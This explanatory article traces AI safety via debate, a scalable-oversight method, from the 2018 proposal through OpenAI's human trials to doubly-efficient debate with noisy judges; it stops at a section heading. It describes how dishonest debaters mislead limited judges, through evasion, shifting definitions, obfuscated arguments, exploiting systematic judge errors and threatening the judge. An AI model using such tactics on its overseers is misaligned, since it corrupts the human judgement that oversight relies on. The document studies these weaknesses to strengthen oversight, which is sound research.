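# How findings about human and AI judges changed the theory of AI safety via debate and its safety case

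## How debate works and what the 2018 proposal assumed about the judge

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to grade. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and training rewards whichever debater the judge picks. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that telling the truth would be the best way to win. This depends heavily on the judge, and much of the later work concerns judges who make mistakes.

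The method responds to a weakness in learning from human feedback. Developers often train a model by rewarding the outputs that people rate highly. Raters must be able to recognise good work, even if they could not do the task themselves. For example, anyone can see whether a simulated robot has landed a backflip. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading the code how it will run. These judges can only reward code for looking right, so that is what training pushes the model towards. Researchers call the problem of giving accurate feedback in these cases scalable oversight.

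One remedy is to have a second AI system point out flaws in the first one's work. But the criticism may be wrong in a way the rater cannot see, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and the reply may need an answer too. Irving and colleagues describe debate as the natural limit of this sequence.

### The game

In its simplest version the game runs as follows.

1. Both debaters see a question.
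2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each debater learns to maximise its own chance of winning.

The debaters can be two copies of one model that improves by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did at Go. People are too slow to judge every training debate, so another model can learn to predict their verdicts and judge most of the debates in their place. After training, the developer can use the model's opening answer without running the rest of the debate.

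Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, she loses. A full comparison of the two places, including things like beaches and flight times, would be a large branching tree of points and counterpoints, but the judge sees only one path through it. That path is informative because each side picked its strongest move at every turn. Similarly, an amateur can learn something about which of two professionals plays better Go by watching them play a single game.

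### Why a weak judge can settle hard questions

Counting prime numbers, another of the 2018 examples, shows the narrowing more exactly. There are 25 primes below 100. Suppose Alice says there are 26. She has to split her claim in two, for example into 15 primes below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. The judge checks that 15 and 11 add up to 26. Bob knows that the second figure should be 10 and challenges it. Alice splits again, into 6 primes from 50 to 74 and 5 from 75 to 99, and Bob challenges the 5. Five challenges later, Alice is defending the claim that 91 is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and Bob wins. If Alice had said 25, she could have given true figures at every split, and no challenge would have helped Bob.

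Each challenge halves the range, so doubling the range adds only one round. A debate about how many of the 2ⁿ numbers with up to n binary digits are prime therefore takes about n rounds, and the judge tests only one number at the end.

Irving and colleagues stated the general result in the language of complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory that a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time judge: an algorithm, H, whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. This is the standard formal model of a competent reasoner with limited time. On its own, H can answer the questions in the class called P. If an AI system may hand it a proof to check, it can answer the questions in NP, where the answer to a question q is yes when there is some x for which H(q, x) accepts.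 With an opponent in the game, the answer is yes when Alice has some statement x such that H accepts whatever Bob says in reply. Further turns add further layers:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

The symbol ∃ ("there is") marks Alice's moves and ∀ ("for every") marks Bob's. The formula is true exactly when Alice can win however Bob plays. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this shape cover every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Some of these problems, such as perfect play in Go with a limit on turns, take exponentially many steps by any known method. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

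The 2018 theorem follows directly. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play gives the right answer. The theorist picks the problem first and then designs a judge to fit it, whereas a developer has to work with the people available. Irving and colleagues called these results "analogies only".

### What has to be true for this to work

The argument needs several things at once, and they can fail independently.

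In the 2018 proposal, the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting game, Bob must know the true count for every range that Alice names, and for long ranges nobody can compute it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) pointed out that the original scheme can require the honest debater to simulate an exponential number of steps. If Bob's computing power were limited, he might be sure that Alice's total is wrong but not know which half to challenge. Later trials with people ran into this difficulty with obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find.

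The proposal also assumes that the debaters play optimally. Real training at best approaches optimal play, and Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that guaranteed even that. In one failure they described, both debaters become honest and, with no lies to expose, lose the skill of exposing them. One debater could then start lying again and win for a while. The debaters must also be roughly equal in strength, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Using the same model for both sides largely prevents this imbalance.

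The 2018 proposal assumes that the judge answers the small question at the end correctly. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that their theory treats judges as "limited but free of error". This assumption matters because the whole verdict depends on that one answer. Suppose the judge believes that 91 is prime, which is an easy mistake to make. Alice now wins with her false total of 26, because she decides which half of each range to say holds the extra prime and can steer the debate to 91.

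Finally, lying must be harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues made this their central claim and said that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. The claim is true by construction for the algorithm H in the theorem, but it may not be true for a person reading an argument about economic policy.

### A first test with a judge that makes mistakes

The 2018 paper contains one formal experiment, with a neural network as the judge. Irving and colleagues trained the judge to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, using only a handful of randomly chosen non-black pixels from each image. It did this badly. In each debate, two debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing real pixels to the judge, which then chose whichever of the two digits it rated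 as more likely. The debaters were search programs with full access to the judge, and they tried 10,000 continuations before each move. The liar tried all nine false digits on every image, and Irving and colleagues counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded.

They also ran a harder version in which the liar did not name a digit in advance and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit. The table gives the judge's accuracy on random pixels beside the honest debater's win rate, averaged over who moved first.

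| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar names no digit | Debate, both digits fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

A poor judge did much better when two opponents chose its evidence. Making the liar commit to a claim at the start accounted for more than two thirds of the gain with four pixels and about half of it with six. This agrees with the theory, in which a fixed claim leaves fewer lines of argument to cover. But the test was easier on the judge in an important respect, because nobody could fake a pixel. The liar could mislead only by selecting from true evidence, whereas a debater who writes sentences can also make false claims.

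When the judge saw six random pixels, its mistakes were scattered more or less anywhere. In the debates that the liar won, they clustered on two digits, because it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that their own rule caused this. Debaters could show only non-black pixels, so an honest debater couldn't point to a dark spot where an 8 would have ink. That may well be the explanation, but the players had still found where this judge was easiest to fool by searching for ways to win, without being told to look for its weaknesses.

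### People as judges

Irving and colleagues had no formal results with human judges. They had played an informal game in which two people argued over whether a photograph hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog. Each could reveal a single pixel, and the honest player usually won. They thought it quite possible to believe that debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for moral questions. Their main worry was belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, the other may have no argument that persuades the judge.

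The rules also require judges to do things that may not come naturally. A debater who is shown to be wrong on one point should lose, however good the other points were, because this rule lets a single path stand for the whole tree. A judge who has just heard a moving argument may not want to apply it. In a debate over a long mathematical proof, the judge might have to check an inference full of unfamiliar terms. Many real questions require weighing several kinds of weak evidence together, which is hard to reduce to one disputed point. OpenAI conceded in its announcement of the proposal that "humans might simply be poor judges". "AI safety via debate" suggested possible remedies, including majority votes, training for judges, and finding out which questions people judge badly so as to avoid them.

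Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, described debate as an amplifier. If a biased judge is willing to correct the bias once somebody points it out, debate could produce better answers than the judge would reach alone. But if the judge enjoys hearing the bias confirmed, a debater's best strategy is to confirm it, and the answers get worse. They guessed that debate helps when the judge is above some threshold of ability and harms below it, but said that this was an intuition and that nobody knew which side of the threshold people fall on. They called for experiments in which people play both debaters and the judge. These experiments are limited because the experimenter must know the right answer to score them, while debate is meant for questions where no one does.

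### Two guarantees and two kinds of error

Theorists judge a debate protocol by two properties, completeness and soundness. Suppose Alice argues for yes and Bob for no on a yes-or-no question. Completeness means that if the true answer is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that if the true answer is no, Alice wins against an honest Bob with probability at most s, whatever she does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require c to be above one half and s below it. In the 2018 setting, where nothing is random and the judge never errs, c is 1 and s is 0. Later papers adjust these guarantees. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, for instance, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) guarantee that an honest Alice can always win, provided that she can break her claim into solvable parts and that small changes in the probabilities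 of those parts would not overturn it. They guarantee an honest Bob a win against a dishonest Alice only on average, but he needs only computation comparable to hers.

How a judge's mistakes affect these guarantees depends on whether they are random. Random errors average out over many judgements. Suppose the judge in the prime-counting game gets the last number wrong one time in ten, independently each time. Then c is 0.9 and s is 0.1, and taking the majority verdict of three debates cuts the chance of a wrong result from 10% to 2.8%. Random errors should also average out during training, according to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which drafts a structured argument that a system is safe to use.

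A judge's systematic errors go in the same direction each time, so repeating the question does not correct them. A panel does not help either if its members share the error, and Irving and Askell note that majority voting can make slightly bad judgement worse. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) argues that the only way to avoid such an error is to ask the judge different questions. This is difficult when nobody knows where the errors are. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues expect these errors to go unnoticed in research that lacks clear criteria for success.

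A judge who believes 91 is prime makes a systematic error. If that is the judge's only mistake, Alice can win every debate in which she claims there are 26 primes below 100, and she will lose whenever she claims 25 and Bob steers the debate towards 91. Optimal play still produces a definite and consistent answer, but that answer is 26, the number of primes below 100 according to this judge.

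## The 2019–2020 trials with human debaters and judges

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI began testing debate with humans as both the debaters and the judge. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the first six months, and *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) covers the work up to December 2020. The team wanted to know whether a non-expert can get correct answers from experts by having them debate each other. The experts stood in for AI systems that know more than their raters.

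### The debates and the evidence from them

Team members and paid contractors played the debaters. One defended the right answer and stayed honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require understanding concepts but little calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water. Does the water level fall, rise or stay the same when the ice melts? (It stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and melts into that same weight.) The team wanted questions that its debaters understood well but that careful judges still got wrong. It had trouble with a puzzle about slinkies, because videos showed what the toy does but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation of why.

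The team first planned a conventional experiment. Debaters would alternate statements of up to 350 characters, and many workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, would read the transcripts and choose an answer. The team would compare their accuracy with that of judges who had read nothing and judges who had read a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. It abandoned this plan. The workers rushed, and the debates still did not work reliably when the team switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate.

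After that the team mostly debated and judged internally, and changed the rules when it found a way for the dishonest debater to get around them. It replaced the statistical comparison with a target that judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate. Neither report gives the number of debates or how often the judges were right. Barnes told Filan (2021), host of a podcast on AI safety research, that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the team's work, which was closer to "fiddling around".

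Informal trials like these can show that a set of rules fails, because a single debate may reveal a trick that a dishonest debater could reuse. They are much weaker evidence that a new rule has fixed the problem. The team knew this and in August 2020 published *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, which offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters. Barnes planned to start with a small pilot, then add participants or offer prizes for dishonest wins. The December update does not report win counts.

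The later trials also used selected judges. Workers from Positly, a service that recruits research participants, had judged badly, apparently because many were inattentive or reasoned poorly. The team then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges were careful readers who did not know the subject, so their performance would be little evidence of how well an average person would judge.

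### Evasion and shifting definitions

In the early free-text debates, the honest debater often could not get the opponent to discuss a weak point. In one exchange about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice's density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked what "varying" meant, and added another question to take control of the conversation. Judges lost track of which objections each side had answered. Some dishonest debaters framed the problem misleadingly and then made only true statements within that framing. Honest debaters who spent the whole debate attacking such a case seemed to do worse than those who presented their own.

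The team responded with a structure that narrows the debate much as the prime-counting game does. The debaters move at the same time. In each round, both must support their position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then object to parts of the other's argument. Each can concede an objection or contest it. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

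This made evasion harder but exposed a problem with ambiguity, because 250 characters are rarely enough to define an unfamiliar concept precisely. In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice together with the air, or only the ice. The ice alone does displace more water once the air has gone, but the ice and air together do not, and the spill depends on the total. If the honest debater denied that the displacement increased, the dishonest debater could claim to have meant only the ice. If the honest debater accepted the increase but denied that water would spill, the dishonest debater could claim to have meant the ice and air together.

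Philosophers call this a motte-and-bailey argument, in which the speaker makes a strong claim and, when challenged, retreats to a weaker one that is easier to defend. The judge could not just penalise vague wording, because the limit could make honest debaters vague too. Barnes told Filan that reading more carefully would not have solved the problem either. If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a layperson does not know which accusation to pursue. The debaters do know, so the team looked for rules that would use their knowledge.

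### Cross-examination

The team adopted a rule that lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent wrote the disputed words. The copy has not seen the later rounds and does not know which part of the argument is under attack. It answers in at most 200 characters. The debater can ask several copies the same question, without the copies being able to communicate, and can quote any answer to the judge. The questioning happens outside the main debate and takes up little of the judge's time.

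In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask the other debater's copies whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If they say only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from greater displacement to spilling. If they say both, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If they disagree, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. The copies could also refuse to answer clearly. Barnes and colleagues hoped that a quoted refusal would count against the debater who gave it, but they thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule.

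The method requires the honest debater to predict how the copies will answer. Two debaters built from one model could do this if they also shared their internal computations. People cannot copy themselves, so the trials could only approximate the rule. In one version, a debater surprised by an answer could replay the debate from the earlier round, which depended on the debaters' good faith. In another, a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds answered the question. The team had not tried this second version when it first described it. The team reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but again gave no figures.

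The team fixed several smaller problems in the same way.

| Problem | Rule |
|---|---|
| Claims that are each true but mislead when taken together | The debaters can argue over which answer the claims in a round support |
| Disputes over whether a loosely worded claim counts as true | The judge chooses the better of two answers to a question |
| A debater who keeps returning to the same point to prevent a decision | Choosing where the debate goes next costs a small part of the score |
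| Overstated confidence | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities instead of for winning |

The penalty for choosing a direction favours the debater who knows where a mistake is. That debater can take the penalty several times and make up for it by winning, whereas a debater attacking a sound argument keeps taking it and finds nothing. The rule on confidence addresses a flaw in win-or-lose scoring. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99%. The exaggerated figure will look better whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98% of the time.

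### What cross-examination adds to the theory

Barnes and colleagues claimed that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that can be checked in exponential time. It contains PSPACE, and most theorists think it is larger. The protocol of Irving and colleagues cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a computer can find the winner of any such game by trying every line of play in turn, storing only one transcript at a time.

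The gain comes from problems too big to describe in a debate. A mathematical version of the iceberg problem arises when a computation has 2ⁿ steps and its memory at any moment holds more than the judge could ever read. A dishonest debater claims a false final result and describes the contents of memory at the start, the halfway point and the end. At least one half must contain an error, but the description of the halfway point is only a summary, so the dishonest debater can interpret it to fit whichever half the opponent challenges.

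With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the dishonest debater for the value of any bit of memory at any step. If the copies would answer all such questions consistently, their answers define the whole computation, even though nobody writes it down. The honest debater can then narrow the error down to smaller and smaller stretches of the computation until only one step remains, which involves few enough bits for the judge to check. If the dishonest debater gives a different value for one of those bits, the honest debater can quote the copy's earlier answer.

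This result keeps the 2018 assumptions of unlimited debaters and a judge who never errs. Barnes and colleagues also suspected that the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing its own. A dishonest debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies, yet the opponent and the copies are all the same model. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates lose unless they choose the same move and have no way to agree on it in secret. Without an equilibrium, the claim that optimal play is honest does not give training a stable strategy to approach.

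### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In one debate, Barnes played both sides of a question about how far water would squirt from two pipes. Barnes was confident in the honest answer, that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise one could build a perpetual-motion machine. To argue the dishonest side, Barnes used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to claim that the pressures differed and so one jet would go further. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the faulty step. Under the team's rules, an argument stands unless the opponent can show a flaw in it.

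Barnes and Christiano called such cases obfuscated arguments, which contain a small number of false steps among so many true ones that a random search is unlikely to find them. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are false. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument in which nearly every step that anyone checks is true.

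Their simplest example concerns prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge, is prime. It is actually the product of two large primes. Bob can easily establish that Alice is wrong, because methods such as the Miller–Rabin test show that a number is composite without finding its factors. No known method can factor a number like this in a feasible time.

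Alice argues that if RSA-2048 were composite, it would have a factor no larger than its square root, about 2¹⁰²⁴. She divides the range up to that number in two and claims that the lower half contains no factor and that the upper half contains none. If both claims were true, RSA-2048 would be prime. Bob knows that one of them is false but not which. He has to pick one, and Alice then splits that half and makes the same two claims again.

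After about 1,024 splits, one candidate number remains. The judge divides RSA-2048 by it, finds a remainder, and correctly rules that it is not a factor, so Alice wins. To beat her, Bob would have had to pick the right half at every split, and by guessing he would manage this about once in 2¹⁰²⁴ debates. If he could do it reliably, he could factor RSA-2048. Alice does not know the factors either, and lying takes her almost no effort.

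The same thing can happen in the prime-counting game. Barnes and colleagues considered debaters who can count exactly in small ranges but can only estimate in large ones. Alice adds a few primes to the true total and spreads the excess evenly over the two halves of the range, then does the same at each further split. Bob's estimates are too rough to show which half is worse. If the range divides into 1,024 small pieces and eight of them contain Alice's excess, Bob has less than a 1% chance of reaching a false count by choosing at random.

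### How common such arguments might be

Barnes and Christiano did not think the RSA example would defeat debate in practice. Bob could present the primality test with a proof that it works, and explain to the judge that mistakes in such a proof are much easier to find than factors of a huge number. Alice's failure to find a mistake would then be good evidence that the proof is correct, while Bob's failure to find a factor would be no evidence for Alice's claim.

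They worried more about arguments that look ordinary, because these are easy to construct. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false statement F. She picks another statement, A, that seems to both debaters as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

A, and A ⇒ F

If A is true, A ⇒ F is false because F is false. If A is false, A ⇒ F counts as true because its condition is not met. So exactly one of the two claims, A and A ⇒ F, is false, and nobody knows which. To defend A, Alice can pick a statement B that is equally likely to be true or false, and claim B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. She can defend A ⇒ F in the same way with another statement. That gives four claims, one of them false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, there would be 1,024 claims and still only one would be false. In a physics debate, Alice would use claims that sound relevant and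 that an honest debater might plausibly make.

Barnes and Christiano wrote that, as far as they could tell, they could build arguments like this for every physics question they were studying. The honest arguments were not different enough to be reassuring. Two of them already had roughly 20 to 30 claims with less than half of the steps filled in, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a claim to side with the honest debater. If 30 claims each have an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 74%.

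One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a separate debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind. The reply was that an expert's reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend. A physicist may have learned from many problems that reasoning about energy is usually cleaner than adding up forces, but have no proof that a layperson could check. Debate suits knowledge that people can lay out step by step, but much expert knowledge comes from experience.

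The evidence that obfuscation is common is weak. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can obfuscate. The team had written and reviewed a number of obfuscated arguments and concluded that people could become good at making them with practice, but it had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later wrote that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work and might be a state that debates tend towards. The pipes debate supports the claim that it emerged naturally, but a few physics questions argued by people who were looking for weaknesses cannot establish whether debates tend towards it.

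Even so, the finding changed what Barnes and Christiano expected from debate. They had hoped that debaters could establish a conclusion by exploring a few branches of an argument far too large to write out. They now thought that if the debaters have only polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which falls far short of NEXP. MA contains the problems for which a prover can write out a proof short enough for a polynomial-time judge to check with the help of random numbers. This limit also leaves less reason to hold a debate, because a developer able to check every step could ask each debater for the full argument and have a model trained to imitate human judges look through it.

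### Limited judges and limited debaters

Evasion and ambiguity work because the judge has little time, sees only part of the argument and does not know the subject. In these cases the honest debater knows what is wrong and needs a way to show it, so the team could respond by changing what the judge reads and which question the judge answers. But these rules still depend on the judge answering the final, narrow question correctly and following instructions. The instructions were demanding. For example, judges had to assume that at least one debater never lies, and accept any claim on which both debaters agree. Barnes told Filan that the team had assumed judges would follow the instructions. A debater might persuade a judge to ignore them, perhaps by threatening something terrible if the judge votes the wrong way.

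Obfuscation exploits the other debater's limited computing power, so it would work even with a perfect judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) restates the prime-number example with a human-judgement oracle, a theoretical stand-in for the judge that answers a single question in one step. Even if the oracle correctly rejected any wrong factor Bob proposed, he would still not know which candidate to choose. With unlimited computing power, Bob could factor RSA-2048 and win, but that power would not help him against a judge who believes that 91 is prime. Later protocols therefore address obfuscation by changing the debaters' task, either making Alice write out her whole argument or letting Bob give probabilities instead of naming the false step.

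## Doubly-efficient debate with a noisy human judge

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which Alice must write out her whole argument and people may disagree about individual steps. They called it doubly-efficient debate because neither the honest debater nor the judge needs much computation. The 2018 proposal gave both debaters unlimited computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, if a problem takes T steps to solve, an honest debater can argue for the solution in not much more than T steps, and must be able to win even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues had left open the empirical question of whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that it is for debates of this kind, under certain assumptions about the argument and the judge.

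### Human judgement as an oracle

The 2018 theory used one algorithm, H, as the judge. The new model splits the judge into a verifier and an oracle, O. The verifier, still a polynomial-time machine, applies the rules of the debate and names the winner. When the rules call for human judgement, the verifier puts a yes-or-no question to O, which answers in one step. Nobody has to know how O arrives at its answers.

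The oracle O may answer randomly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest thinking of each answer as coming from a person picked at random. If three quarters of people would say yes to a question, O answers yes with probability 3/4, and asking again means picking a new person at random.

The debaters can consult O too, but in practice a debater does this by predicting what people would say, since language models have learned a lot about how people answer questions. A debater can misreport its prediction. Only the verifier's questions go to real people and take human time. After training, the two models still debate but no people take part, and the developer trusts Alice's output unless Bob objects.

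The theory also needs a definition of the right answer. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher plans to search the literature, discard any study with a clear methodological flaw, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. People have to judge whether a study has a clear flaw. This plan is an example of a reference computation, M, which is a long procedure that someone with enough resources could carry out by asking people at every step that needs judgement. The right answer is whatever M would produce if O answered those questions. The debate should reach the same answer with far fewer questions to O.

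If everyone would give the same answer to every question, this is fairly easy. Alice writes out the complete record of running M. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the verifier checks it against the few entries it depends on, asking a person at most one question. If the final answer is false, at least one step must not follow from the earlier ones, and Bob can find it by running M himself. Alice also cannot use the obfuscated argument about RSA-2048, because she would have to write out checks on about 2¹⁰²⁴ possible factors.

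### The protocol for random answers

When people disagree, M has no single correct record. Suppose a quarter of people think a certain study is sound. Alice could record it as sound or as flawed, whichever suits her, since a person asked about it could give either answer. If she did this at every step, she could steer M to almost any conclusion while recording only possible answers. The protocol prevents this by making her state probabilities and then not letting her choose the outcome.

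1. Alice claims that M answers yes with probability at least 2/3, and Bob disputes this.
2. At each step of M, Alice states the probability that the next entry in the record is 1, given the earlier entries it depends on.
3. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part of the sum.
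4. If the result is no larger than Alice's stated probability, the next entry is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
5. Bob either accepts the step, and the debate moves on, or challenges Alice's probability.
6. If Bob challenges, the verifier puts the disputed question to O many times and works out the share of yes answers. Bob wins if this share is too far from Alice's figure, and Alice wins if it is close. The debate ends there.
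7. If Bob never challenges, the last entry decides the debate. Alice wins if it is 1.

The jointly chosen number is fair as long as at least one debater picks at random. Even if Alice's copy always answers 0.3, adding a random number from Bob's copy and dropping the whole part makes every value equally likely. The copies work as they do in Barnes and colleagues' cross-examination, so neither can see the other's number before choosing its own.

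In the caffeine debate, Alice might state that 3/4 of people would find a clear flaw in a particular study. If the joint number is 0.6, which is below 3/4, the study counts as flawed and drops out of the analysis. Bob cannot object to the draw, but he can object to the 3/4 if he expects that only half of people would see a flaw. The verifier then asks people about that one study.

If a dishonest Alice misstates a probability by a lot, Bob notices and challenges it, and the people the verifier asks will almost certainly prove him right. If all her misstatements are slight, Bob may let them pass, but then the debate has in effect run M with a slightly different oracle, whose answers have the probabilities Alice stated. The proof therefore needs a limit on how much the result of M can change when the oracle changes slightly.

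### The K-Lipschitz condition

That limit is the K-Lipschitz condition. Let P[Mᴼ(x) = 1] be the probability that M answers yes to question x when O supplies the judgements. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every other oracle O′ and every question x,

|P[Mᴼ(x) = 1] − P[Mᴼ′(x) = 1]| < K · max over z of |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|

Here z ranges over all the questions M could ask the oracle. If O′ differs from O by at most one percentage point on every question, the result can shift by at most K percentage points.

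Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two statistics for a yes-or-no question put to a whole population. A small change in each person's probability of saying yes hardly changes the average answer, but it can completely change the parity, meaning whether the number of yes answers is odd or even. If 1,000 people are all certain to say no, the number of yes answers is zero, which is even. If each person instead has a 0.1% chance of saying yes, the average moves by a tenth of a percentage point, while the chance of an odd number jumps from zero to 43%. We never know people's answers that precisely, so it makes little sense to base a decision on their parity.

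Any computation with T steps satisfies the condition for some K that grows no faster than T. The interesting case is when K stays small however long the argument gets. An honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 if M would answer yes with probability above 2/3, and a dishonest Alice wins with probability at most 2/5 if that probability is below 1/3.

### What a constant number of judgements means

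The number of human judgements in this theorem depends on K but not on T. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it as constant, which is true when K is fixed. They set d to 150K, rounded up, and have the verifier ask O the disputed question 192·d²·log 100 times. The logarithm is natural because it comes from a sampling-error bound written in powers of e. The figures for K = 1 are as follows.

| Quantity | Formula | Value for K = 1 |
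|---|---|---|
| Accuracy an honest Alice aims for | 1/(8d) | 1/1,200 |
| Gap at which the verifier rules against Alice | 1/(4d) | 1/600 |
| Gap at which an honest Bob challenges | 1/(2d) | 1/300 |
| Human judgements for one dispute | 192·d²·log 100 | 19.9 million |
| Predicted judgements per step for each honest debater, if T = 1,000 | 192·d²·log(100T) | 49.7 million |

So if Bob challenges Alice's claim that 3/4 of people would find a flaw in one caffeine study, the verifier has to ask about 20 million people, or about 80 million with K = 2. An opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The verifier needs to be within a twelfth of a point, and the sample has to grow with the square of the precision. Raising the honest debater's chance of winning from 3/5 to 95% by majority vote takes about 67 debates, or up to 1.3 billion judgements if every debate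 ends in a challenge that requires 20 million.

Running M once with real people takes at most one judgement per step. So for any argument with fewer than about 20 million steps, asking people for every judgement M needs would take fewer human judgements than holding the debate.

The constants could be much better. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound sharper than the one in the proof, gives the same reliability for a single dispute with about 3.3 million answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of the proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step. Its constants differ from the paper's, and they advise trusting the Lean version if in doubt. According to its documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the computer-checked theorem covers correctness but not memory use. A debate without a challenge needs no human judgements. When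 there is a dispute, the theorem shows that the number of judgements required to settle it need not grow with the length of the argument, which matters for arguments too long for anyone to read. The theorem does not give a practical estimate of how much human labour debate would take.

The verifier could make millions of queries if it queried a model trained to predict people's answers, as in the 2018 proposal. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such models learn from a limited number of human judgements and are likely to be flawed, and a flawed model will repeat its mistake however often the verifier asks.

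### Noise and consistent errors

The protocol handles disagreement among raters well. If one person in ten misreads a question at random, the probabilities of O's answers change slightly. The debaters predict the changed probabilities and the verifier measures them, so no single careless rater can decide a debate.

Suppose that M asks people whether each number below 100 is prime, and that 80% of them say yes to 91. An honest Alice has to state a probability of 0.8. If she states 0 because she knows that 91 is 7 times 13, Bob can challenge her, and about 80% of the 20 million answers will be yes, so Bob wins. The sampling makes the verifier more certain of what people believe, even though most of them are wrong. The theorem still holds because it defines the right answer as the one M gives with O's answers, which means that an honest debater in this theory is one that predicts people's answers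 correctly.

The Lipschitz condition gives some protection against a bias that is small on every question. Suppose the real oracle differs from one that always judges well by at most five percentage points on any question. If M is 1-Lipschitz, its chance of answering yes differs by less than five points between the two oracles. But the bound depends on the largest difference on any question. The mistake about 91 is a difference of 80 points, so one such question makes the bound useless. Whether the final answer is then wrong depends on how much weight M puts on that question.

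Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged this gap. They asked whether debate could still work if O gave wrong answers to a limited set of questions, or to a randomly chosen set, but did not answer either question. In their conference slides, they listed bias in human judgements as future work, since debaters may exploit questions that people systematically get wrong. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, describes people's biases as highly correlated across time and across judges.

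### The price: an argument that people could check in full

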